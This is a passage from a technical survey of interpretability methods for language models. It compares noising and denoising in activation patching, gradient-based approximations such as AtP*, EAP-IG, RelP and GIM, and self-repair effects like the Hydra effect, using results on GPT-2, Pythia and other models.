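For GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompt in each pair has the same template as the clean one but three unrelated names. They ranked all 144 heads from the most helpful (1) to the most harmful (144). The table gives some of their results, measured in logit difference.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
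|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.58 (1) | +0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.48 (4) | +0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | +0.08 (12) | −0.02 (128) | −0.10 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | +1.21 (1) | +1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.02 (19) | +1.08 (2) | +1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.00 (63) | +0.54 (5) | +0.54 |
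| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.00 (62) | +0.45 (7) | +0.45 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | +0.37 |

The top 26 heads by noising effect include 19 of the circuit's 26, and the top 26 by denoising effect include 14.

Noising underrates the heads that write the answer. Four of the backup heads, which behave much like name movers, fall from ranks 4–12 under denoising to ranks 15–128 under noising. Head 9.6 is the second most helpful head under denoising, but under noising it appears to be one of the most harmful. Ranking by absolute size would bring it back near the top with the wrong sign. These negative interactions show that a name mover's output helps less when the rest of the model is working, but not that another head took over its function.

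Denoising misses most of the heads that prepare the answer. Of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, it puts only 5.5 in the top 26, whereas noising puts all nine there. The metric, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", helps to explain this. The corrupted prompt contains neither name, so restoring the signal about which name is repeated can only shift the name movers' attention from one unrelated name towards another, which hardly affects the metric. The S-inhibition head 8.6 drops from first place under noising to 133rd under denoising, presumably for the same reason.

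The corrupted prompt with the least interaction is not necessarily the best one. When the two names swap roles, the rankings nearly agree, but noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. Using unrelated names reveals these heads, and almost all of their measured effect is interaction.

The averages also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

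### Compiled models as benchmarks

Researchers would like to test importance scores on models whose circuits they already know. Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, provides such models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in all 129 Tracr programs in InterpBench, a collection of models for testing interpretability methods. In 99 programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

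Tracr gives each variable in the program its own set of directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a variable therefore affects only the operations that use it. An interaction can occur only if one of those operations also reads something else that differs between the two inputs, such as a second count to compare with the first.

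Noising and denoising must give the same score wherever the interaction is zero. A benchmark built on these programs therefore mostly can't show whether a method would miss redundant components or components that depend on others. Success on it shows that a method works when effects are additive, which is a useful check on the code but gives little evidence about how the method performs on GPT-2 or larger models.

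### Choosing the corrupted prompt and the metric

Researchers knew that patching was sensitive to such choices before anyone described this as an interaction. In 2022, Meng and colleagues studied how GPT-2 XL completes facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, restored MLP outputs from the clean run, and found that the effect of restoring them was concentrated in early and middle layers at the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts but replaced the subject with another, such as "The Colosseum", instead of adding noise. The clear peak that noise had produced around layer 16 largely disappeared. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many adjacent MLPs they restored together.

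Restoring several MLPs together also made the effect look more concentrated in a few layers than it was. For groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint effect peaked at 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the separate effects.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms as well as removing information. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers gave the right name 58% of their attention on average. When they replaced the repeated name with the other one, the pattern stayed the same with the names' roles reversed. Under noise, the name movers gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after a replacement but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing tokens where possible. They don't claim that noise always exaggerates effects, and on some arithmetic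 tasks in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

The choice of metric also affected which heads stood out. After a token replacement, the probability of the original right answer averaged only 3%, so a patch could lower it by at most 3 percentage points on average. The negative name mover 11.10 did not stand out from the other heads when measured by probability, but it did when measured by logit difference, which has no such floor.

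The choice of corrupted token also changed the result. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the name movers, whereas corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" found all three with almost every technique. All these experiments used denoising on models with at most six billion parameters, and Zhang and Nanda left the comparison with noising for later work.

A patch can only reveal components whose output differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list corrupted IOI prompts and what each one traces. The list below is adapted to the clean prompt "Mary and John … John", where the right answer is "Mary", the first of the two names.

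| Corrupted prompt | What differs | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The right answer and its position | Both the name and the position of the answer |
| John and Mary … Mary | The right answer, but not its position | The name of the answer |
| Mary and John … Alice | No name is repeated | Whatever depends on the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names | All the components that matter for the task |

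None of the rows can be used to identify a component that only makes the model expect a name, because every corrupted prompt also calls for a name. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with small differences between the clean and corrupted prompts to narrow down what a component tracks, then using large differences to confirm a finished hypothesis. Small differences also suit both directions of patching, since denoising tends to detect too little and noising too much.

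Even a large patching effect may not come from the information the researcher had in mind. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on simple tasks such as arithmetic with clock times. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing five heads damaged performance on the time problems, and restoring the leading head's clean output in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from its own removal. To test whether this head's output specifies addition or subtraction, Quirke copied it from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21 nats, but a control patch from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target raised it by 1.34, so the head's output had carried over something general about the source prompt rather than its operation.

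All eight heads and sets of heads that passed the same-prompt repair test failed this transfer test. However, Quirke had no positive case showing that the method could detect such a signal in a real model's attention heads, so the failures don't prove that the signal is absent. They do show the value of a control patch from a prompt where the supposed information is the same.

### When ablation and patching pick different layers

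Denoising and ablation can also locate a model's important components in different layers. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that reads a table of examples and predicts the missing value in a new row. The version they used has 18 layers, with three heads in each layer's attention between columns. On a table where the target was a·b + c, ablating head 2 in layer 0 had about five times the effect of ablating any other head. Denoising head 2 had the largest effect in layer 6.

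On a second table, with 50 columns and a target equal to the square of their sum, the denoising effect of head 0 peaked in layer 5 and its ablation effect peaked in layer 15. For the other two heads, the largest changes from patching in the clean output were in the wrong direction, further from the prediction's clean value.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the layer where a head is most necessary differs from the layer where restoring it helps most. The evidence is thin because it comes from two synthetic tables. Heads with the same number in different layers are also separate components, so what is true of head 2 in layer 0 need not be true of head 2 in layer 6.

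Patching and ablation can disagree even without an interaction. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that when effects are additive, patching a component changes the metric by the difference between its contributions on the two prompts, while removing it changes the metric by its contribution on one prompt, so the size of one change doesn't limit the size of the other.

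In a version of Khemais's example with two components, each contributes +1 on the clean prompt and −½ on the corrupted one, and the metric is their sum. The clean run gives 2 and the corrupted run gives −1. Patching one clean output into the corrupted run gives 1 − ½ = +½, which flips the decision. Setting the same component to zero in the corrupted run gives −½, which doesn't. A researcher would call the component decisive after patching it but dispensable after zeroing it, even though the two components don't interact.

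In the same example, noising and denoising both give 1½. Comparing ablation with patching therefore can't reveal an interaction by itself, but a difference between noising and denoising always does. In TabPFN, the head in layer 0 might write something the model relies on for every input. Ablation would detect this, but patching would not if the head's output was the same in both runs.

### An error to control for, or information to report

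Researchers who want each component to have its own score treat interaction as an error. Khemais starts from an additive model of the components' contributions and derives a formula for the term it omits when a head changes the input to the MLP in its own layer. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, the additive model predicted the results of ablation less well when this term was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 sets of ablations. After the first 14 sets, there seemed to be a clear threshold below which the additive model could be trusted, but the threshold failed on the other 25.

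In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) write the effect of changing a set of heads as the sum of the heads' direct contributions plus a remainder, and prove how accurate the sum is if the remainder is small. They don't assume the remainder is small in practice, so they use the sum only to shortlist heads and then intervene on the candidates together.

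Their selection rule combines removal and replacement, because removing heads can merely disrupt the model, while replacing their outputs can change an answer that other components would have preserved. They tested it on Pythia-410M with prompts that contain different numbers of the letters B and C. They measured how these counts changed the model's preference between two words. With all the Bs first, ablating a single head removed 91% of this change, and swapping in the head's average output from the other condition reproduced the change with a score of 0.97 out of 1. With all the Cs first, ablating 12 heads removed only 66% of the change, and swapping in their average outputs scored only 0.76.

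Another way to get a single score is to average the two directions. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) ranks components by the mean of their noising and denoising effects over 71 prompt pairs. This gives the component half of the interaction:

average = denoising effect + ½ × interaction

The rule weights noising and denoising equally, but it gives ½ in all three rows of the earlier toy table, so it doesn't show whether a component is redundant, dependent on another or additive. In that study, the attention layers at the top of the ranking had much larger noising effects than denoising effects. The average alone would not have shown that these layers depend on other parts of the model.

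The alternative is to report the interaction as a finding. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats odd patching results as evidence that the chosen site interacts non-linearly with the rest of the computation, rather than as faults in the definition. Vaidyanathan and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view. In the IOI circuit, name movers tend to have a large denoising effect and a negative interaction. The heads that prepare the answer have almost no denoising effect and a positive interaction. Negative name movers also have a positive interaction, but their denoising effect is negative. These two numbers per head are enough to recover much of a classification that originally took extensive manual work.

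However, the sign of the interaction does not reliably indicate a head's role. Only five of the eight backup name movers have a negative interaction. The heads that prepare the answer and the negative name movers both have positive interactions, though they relate to the S-inhibition heads in opposite ways. The interactions were also easier to interpret because the roles in this circuit were already known and fairly distinct. In a model where each function is spread over many components, the interaction would mix several relationships and be much harder to interpret.

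Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that fully separating the effects of each component requires controlling for interactions. The only methods guaranteed to control for them search over combinations of components, which is infeasible for large models. Patching several components together also adds further interactions among them. Reporting both effects is therefore the better default, because a single score can only include all of the interaction, part of it or none of it.

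The second direction takes one more run per component. Patching the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in both directions takes 288 patched runs per prompt pair instead of 144, plus 2 unpatched runs in either case. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, it takes more than 2,000 runs per pair, and a study may use hundreds of pairs.

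## Gradient estimates of patching

Those counts assume that each run patches a head's output at all token positions at once. To find out where in the prompt a head matters, researchers have to patch each position separately, which multiplies the number of runs by the prompt's length. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so a 100-token prompt needs 120,000 runs in one direction. Patching every neuron at every position is infeasible. In *AtP*, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for one 1,024-token prompt in DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B.

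Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from a gradient, without running the patches. It requires two ordinary runs of the model (forward passes) and one backward pass, which computes gradients and uses about as much compute as two forward passes. Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching* that, in the GPT-2 XL example, this takes 30,000 times less compute than running every patch.

### The first-order estimate

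Let Y(h) be the metric in the clean run when a component outputs h, and let h_c and h_x be its clean and corrupted outputs. Let g be the gradient of Y at h_c, which gives the change in the metric per unit change in each number of the output. If Y were linear, then

Y(h_x) = Y(h_c) + g·(h_x − h_c)

The noising effect is Y(h_c) − Y(h_x), so the estimate is

noising effect ≈ g·(h_c − h_x)

The procedure has three steps:

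1. Run the corrupted prompt and store every component's output.
2. Run the clean prompt and store every output there too.
3. Work backwards from the metric through the clean run, which yields g for every component at once.

After that, each component needs only a subtraction and a dot product. To estimate denoising, one takes the gradient in the corrupted run instead, as Nanda does. The gate score that Michel and colleagues used for heads is the same formula, but with h_x replaced by zero and an absolute value added.

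By Taylor's theorem, the estimate's leading error term grows with the square of the difference between the two outputs. This fits Nanda's experience that the estimate is decent for small activations, such as head outputs, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream.

A second backward pass gives estimates in both directions, but the gap between them does not measure the interaction. Write δ_M and δ_B, as before, for the changes in the component and its bypass, and suppose that the second derivatives H are constant. Then

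estimated noising − estimated denoising = δ_Mᵀ H (δ_M + δ_B) = interaction + δ_Mᵀ H δ_M

The last term comes from the curvature of the component's own response, so the two estimates can differ even for a component that has no interaction.

### Saturated attention

An attention head computes a score for each position it can read from, as the dot product of a query vector at the reading position and a key vector at the position it reads. A softmax turns the scores into weights. If a patch changes only one score, the weight on that position is a sigmoid,

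weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s is the score relative to those of the other positions. Suppose s is 6 in the clean run and the patch lowers it to −6.

- True change in the weight: 0.0025 − 0.9975 ≈ −0.995
- Slope at s = 6: 0.9975 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0025
- Linear estimate: slope × (−12) ≈ −0.03

The head stops attending to the position, but the estimate captures only about 3% of the change. Starting from the corrupted run doesn't help, because the sigmoid is just as flat at −6. The estimate can also be too large. At s = 0 the slope is 0.25, so a patch to −6 gives an estimate of −1.5 when the true change is −0.498.

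Kramár and colleagues found this problem in Pythia-12B with a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country and a corrupted version about Beijing. Attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low, and patching many of these changed an attention weight a lot. They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, then multiplying the change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the example, this uses the true change of −0.995 instead of −0.03. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

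The fix covers patches to a head's own queries and keys, but not patches to an earlier head's output that change those queries and keys. For example, the estimate for an S-inhibition head in the IOI circuit still uses the ordinary softmax gradient of the name movers, and can fail when their attention is saturated.

### Cancelling gradients

If a component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can reduce the estimated total effect to almost zero. For example, if the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is +1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

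The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through one layer's output to zero, which removes every path through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. If the example comes from an 11-layer model and the indirect effect runs through a single layer, dropping that layer gives an estimate of 10. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other nine gives 0.1. The score is (10 + 0 + 0.9)/10 = 1.09. The component no longer looks negligible, though the score is this close to the true value only by coincidence.

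Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation explained the three most serious misses that GradDrop corrected among the MLP neurons of Pythia-12B. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

### What the fixes achieve

The method with both fixes is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. At each position, they treated each head's query, key, value and output, and each MLP neuron, as separate candidates. Each method ranked the candidates, and real patching then checked them in that order. They compared the methods by the number of forward passes needed to find the candidates with the largest true effects.

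Plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives tested, including patching random subsets and patching fixed blocks of candidates, but AtP\* found important candidates that it missed. For attention in the Barcelona example, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. For MLP neurons, GradDrop moved the worst misses far up the ranking. GradDrop helped less when results were averaged over many prompt pairs, because whether effects cancel depends on the pair. For averages, the paper recommends only the softmax fix for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons.

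Both versions were only somewhat less effective when the clean and corrupted prompts were unrelated passages of ordinary text instead of a carefully matched pair.

The experiments didn't measure how often a candidate ranks too high, because one extra run is enough to rule it out. They also didn't measure whether the estimated sizes were right. The results therefore don't justify reporting the estimates themselves as importance scores. Kramár and colleagues are also less confident about whole layers, where each patch is larger.

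### A bound on what the ranking missed

Even AtP\* can miss an important component, so Kramár and colleagues devised a check for the components outside the top of its ranking. They patch many random subsets of these components, including each one with probability p. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives the largest effect that any of these components could plausibly have, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%. In their experiments, the check covered everything outside the top 1,024.

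The comparison is exact on average only if effects add up. Suppose each pair of components has a fixed interaction, which here means the effect of patching both minus the sum of their separate effects. Then

expected difference = effect of the component + p × (sum of its interactions with the others)

For example, with p = 0.1, a component with an effect of 0.5 and interactions that sum to −4 has an expected difference of 0.1. The bound is then too optimistic for components whose effects are hidden by redundancy. A smaller p reduces this bias, but the check needs more runs because each subset contains fewer components.

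### Averaging the gradient along a path

A gradient taken at only one end of the patch can be misleading. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean states. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applied this to attribution patching in a method called EAP-IG, which multiplies the average gradient by the difference in a component's output between the two states. EAP-IG scores edges (connections between two components), but the same calculation works for components. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) chose EAP-IG on the grounds that plain gradients often leave key intermediate components out of a circuit.

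In the sigmoid example, the average slope at five evenly spaced points (s = 4.8, 2.4, 0, −2.4 and −4.8) is 0.0837. Multiplying this by −12 gives −1.005, within 1% of the true change of −0.995. As the number of points increases, the estimate converges to the true value, because integrating a slope recovers the total change. The method doesn't depend on which function causes the curvature, so it works for softmax, LayerNorm and MLP activation functions.

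The path gives the exact effect of a particular patch, though, only if it changes that component alone and leaves the rest of the run clean. Doing this separately for each component would lose most of the computation saved by using gradients. Li and Subramani describe the usual shortcut, which moves the whole input from corrupted to clean and scores all components together. The activations that bypass a component then change along with it. If the second derivatives are constant and all activations move in straight lines, the result is the average of the noising and denoising effects. These conditions won't hold exactly in a real transformer, but the calculation shows that the usual version of EAP-IG doesn't estimate either patching effect alone.

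EAP-IG needs a forward and backward pass for each point. With a typical choice of around 10 points, it takes several times as much compute as plain attribution patching but far less than patching every component.

### Relevance patching

The alternative is to keep a single backward pass and change its rules. Relevance patching (*RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) treats LayerNorm's divisor as a constant and changes how the backward pass handles the MLPs' activation function. In GPT-2, that function is GELU(x) = x·Φ(x), where Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. RelP holds Φ(x) fixed, so it uses the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point on the curve instead of the curve's slope at that point.

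At x = 1, GELU is 0.84 and its slope is 1.08. If a patch sets x to 0, the output falls by 0.84. RelP predicts that exactly, while the ordinary gradient predicts 1.08. If the patch sets x to −1, the output falls by 1.00, while RelP predicts 1.68 and the ordinary gradient predicts 2.17. RelP is more accurate than the ordinary gradient for larger changes but less accurate for very small ones.

Some newer models have MLPs that multiply two intermediate results together. For these, RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting the shared input twice. RelP takes as much compute as attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real noising on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in which the two names swap roles. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and true effects.

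| Model | Attention, attribution patching | Attention, RelP | MLPs, attribution patching | MLPs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.717 | 0.981 |
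| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP approximates patching much better than attribution patching does for MLPs in GPT-2. Attribution patching is especially inaccurate for the first MLP of GPT-2 small, which works like an extension of the embedding, and RelP comes much closer to the patching result. For attention, the two methods usually perform similarly, except in GPT-2 large. RelP applied no special rule to attention in these experiments, so saturated attention weights remain a problem. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, neither method tracks patching well.

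Swapping the names is also a mild corruption, and it is the one for which noising and denoising nearly agreed in GPT-2 small. Correlation ignores scale, so estimates that were all ten times too large would still have a correlation of 1 with the true effects.

### Aiming at joint effects

Edin and colleagues, in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, identify another way for softmax gradients to vanish. Let s_j be the attention weight on position j, a_j the score behind it, and g_j the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Then

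gradient with respect to a_j = s_j × Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

If the positions with substantial weight all supply the same information, their g values are equal and the sum is close to zero. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two positions that each supply the value 1 and ignores a third that supplies 0. Suppressing either of the first two scores moves the attention to the other, and the output stays at 1. Suppressing both lowers the output to 0. Edin and colleagues found cases like this in every input for the seven models they studied, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

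Their method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It freezes LayerNorm's divisor.
- It divides the gradient by 2 wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If a query is 4X and a key is 5X, then at X = 3 their product is 180, but the gradient estimate for removing X is 360.
- It recomputes the attention weights with all scores divided by 2, which spreads the attention more evenly.

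The last change keeps the gradient from vanishing. With scores of 4, 4 and 0 in the example, the factor s₁s₃ that controls the first position's gradient is 0.0045. Halving the scores raises it to 0.030.

GIM takes about as much compute as attribution patching, but it estimates what would happen if all the redundant attention scores changed together, rather than the effect of patching a single component. When two positions are interchangeable, changing one score has no effect, so the ordinary gradient is correctly near zero. In Llama-3.2-1B, GIM approximated the joint effect of ablating the two largest scores much better than the ordinary gradient did. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that they "naively assumed" a change would always affect all the interacting scores, and that dividing by 2 is too coarse when a component feeds the query more than the key.

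GIM was tested on the *MIB* benchmark by building circuits from the edges it scored highest, at ten sizes. The benchmark score is the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuits keep, averaged over sizes. It can exceed 1 because leaving out harmful components can make a circuit's logit difference larger than the full model's.

| How the edges were scored | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, IOI | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
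|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, moving the input | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |
| Real patching of every edge | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

Attribution patching did no better than chance on IOI in the Qwen model, so the choice of estimate matters. But EAP-IG and GIM both scored higher than real patching in that model, which couldn't happen if the benchmark rewarded closeness to patching. On a second version of the score, which penalises circuits for outperforming the full model, GIM was only about as good as EAP-IG. A high benchmark score is therefore not evidence that a method estimates patching accurately.

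The corrected methods also disagree with each other. In the five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters that Li and Subramani studied, the average rank correlation between the EAP-IG and RelP scores of components was only 0.36. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared 23% of the components that appeared in either one. By comparison, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. The methods may disagree partly because EAP-IG averages over states between the two prompts, while RelP uses the state at only one of them. Still, which components appear important depends heavily on which method is used.

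Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, do without the second prompt. They hold all attention weights and MLP activations at their normal values and pass credit for the answer backwards through the resulting linear model. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this recovered the known connections between the circuit's heads, but components in the first layer received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the task. On control prompts without the task, circuit members in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while first-layer components appeared about as often. Patching includes this comparison automatically, since a component with the same output on both prompts scores zero.

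### Is LayerNorm to blame?

Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm was a major source of error in attribution patching. If a patch changes only the length of the residual stream vector, LayerNorm cancels the change, so the gradient in that direction is zero. The gradient is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of a large patch that also rotates the vector.

Baroni and colleagues tested whether removing LayerNorm makes the gradient estimate more accurate, using their version of GPT-2 small without LayerNorm. On 480 IOI prompts, they patched the residual stream before each layer, where the estimate is known to be poor. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors across positions and subtracted the LayerNorm-free model's total from that of a control model, which they had trained further with LayerNorm in place. A positive difference would mean that removing LayerNorm had reduced the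 error. The difference averaged −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so there was no improvement.

They conclude that most of the error comes from other non-linear steps, which leaves the softmax and the MLPs' activation function. The *RelP* results fit this explanation. For the residual stream in the ordinary GPT-2 small, RelP raised the correlation with real patching from 0.753 to 0.968 by changing only the treatment of LayerNorm and the activation function. If LayerNorm matters little, the activation function is more likely than the softmax to be the main source of error. This evidence is indirect, because the additional training could have made other parts of the LayerNorm-free model less linear. The test is also weak evidence about single heads and MLPs, whose outputs are much smaller than the whole stream.

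### When the estimate is exact

Better estimates bring the scores closer to patching, but not necessarily closer to a component's importance. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026), which seems to show gradients failing, illustrates the difference. Ye trained transformers with four layers and four heads per layer to reverse or sort lists of numbers, then compared each component's gradient score with the effect of ablating it. The rank correlation averaged 0.72 for reversal but 0.27 for sorting, and it was −0.18 in one of the ten sorting models. The gradient ranked second-layer heads too high and last-layer heads too low.

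Ye's score is the size of the gradient with respect to a component's weights. It involves neither the component's output nor a replacement for it, so the result doesn't test attribution patching. In the sorting models, removing one of the heads that the gradient supposedly overrated lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that individual ablation predicts, but that figure compares removing several heads with removing one. There were about 3.5 such heads per model, so if the joint test removed all of them, the individual drops would add up to about 11 points, and the joint drop was roughly four times that.

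Even so, the high gradient scores were arguably less wrong than they looked. The model depended on these components as a group, which ablating them one at a time did not reveal. In another of Ye's tests on the sorting models, removing the two most overrated components did more damage on average than removing the two most underrated ones (25 points versus 14), though the results varied widely between models.

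Even an exact estimate of the effect of noising a single component would hide the same redundancy. The estimate also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt, metric and direction (noising or denoising). When the corrupted prompt contains unrelated names, name mover head 9.6 in GPT-2 small looks harmful under noising and helpful under denoising, and no improvement to the gradient estimate can resolve that disagreement.

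Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, and recommends checking the highest-scoring components with real patching. This catches components whose importance the gradient overestimated, but checking by noising alone would confirm that head 9.6 is harmful.

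## Self-repair: when other components make up for a removed one

Ablation measures a net loss, so self-repair by later components can make an important component look unimportant. The name movers in GPT-2 small are the standard example. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used IOI prompts on which the model's average logit difference was 2.57. The three name movers directly contributed 2.52, but setting all three outputs to zero lowered the logit difference only to 2.29.

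Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as

self-repair = change in the metric − change in the component's own direct effect

For the name movers, this is −0.28 − (−2.52) = 2.24, so the rest of the model made up for almost 90% of what they had been adding. Ranking heads by ablation would place the name movers far too low. It would also rank the heads that compensate for them too low, because those heads contribute little until the name movers are removed.

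### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in one circuit of one small model. McGrath and colleagues showed in 2023 that compensation also happens in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the model's top answer. For each attention layer and each MLP, they measured the direct effect on this logit, with the normalisation frozen, and the drop in the logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

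On most prompts and in most layers, the drop was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer also deprives later layers of input. The two measures were only weakly correlated outside the late layers.

McGrath and colleagues ablated a layer and recomputed the direct effect of every later one. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. The late MLPs, which normally push the leading answer down, pushed it down less after the ablation.

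Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, but even there it restored only about 70% of the lost logit. Its size followed the removed layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance. But almost all of the compensation at that depth came from MLPs that suppressed the answer less, and hardly any came from attention layers that took over. Attention layers took over more when the removed layer was a few layers earlier, so the name "Hydra effect" fits better there.

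These experiments removed whole attention layers and used only factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed single heads on ordinary text in several model families, and found repair in all of them, mostly in the later layers. The repair was just as erratic as McGrath and colleagues had found, although Rushing and Nanda had expected smaller ablations to give cleaner results. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without a head that had been helping. They reject any simple rule such as "the model repairs 70% of what a late head does".

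Self-repair may be less of a problem for finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. An important head can lose much of its measured effect and still stand out. Ablation is more likely to miss borderline heads, especially if the model repairs some of them much more than others.

### Repair by LayerNorm

Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair for heads in the last layer of Pythia models. Attention and MLP run in parallel there, so only the final LayerNorm comes after such a head. It compensates through the rescaling described earlier. If the ablation shortens the residual stream, the divisor shrinks, which scales up everything left in the stream. A 2% smaller divisor adds about 0.3 to a logit of 15.

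Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, because components that predict the same token tend to write in similar directions. Rushing and Nanda measured this for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The LayerNorm divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with a resampled one, 99% with its average and 100% with zeros. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had directly contributed to it.

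Rushing and Nanda estimate LayerNorm's share at around 30%. For each token, they divided the repair due to LayerNorm by the head's direct effect, limited the result to between 0% and 100% because many values were extreme, and then averaged. The figure is therefore a share of the direct effect, although the paper also describes it as a share of the repair. These can be very different. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a repair of 0.3, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, which is half of the repair. Rushing and Nanda treat the average as a sign that the effect is sizeable rather than as a precise measurement.

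### Erasure and anti-erasure

Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, and a later MLP reads this and subtracts 0.7x, which is called erasure. The early component's direct effect is x, but removing it also stops the MLP from subtracting 0.7x, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. By the definition above, the model has repaired 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

No component has taken over anything here. The MLP was cancelling most of the contribution in the normal run too, so 0.3x is a fair measure of what the early component achieved. McGrath and colleagues make the contrast sharper with a toy model in which an output y is the sum of a component's value x and a later response to it:

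| | Response while x is present | Response after removing x | y in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete erasure | −x | 0 | 0 |
| Complete repair by a backup | 0 | x | x |

The ablation score is zero in both rows, even though the component never influences the output in the erasure row and produces the whole output in every normal run in the backup row. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher has to compare the later components' contributions before and after the ablation.

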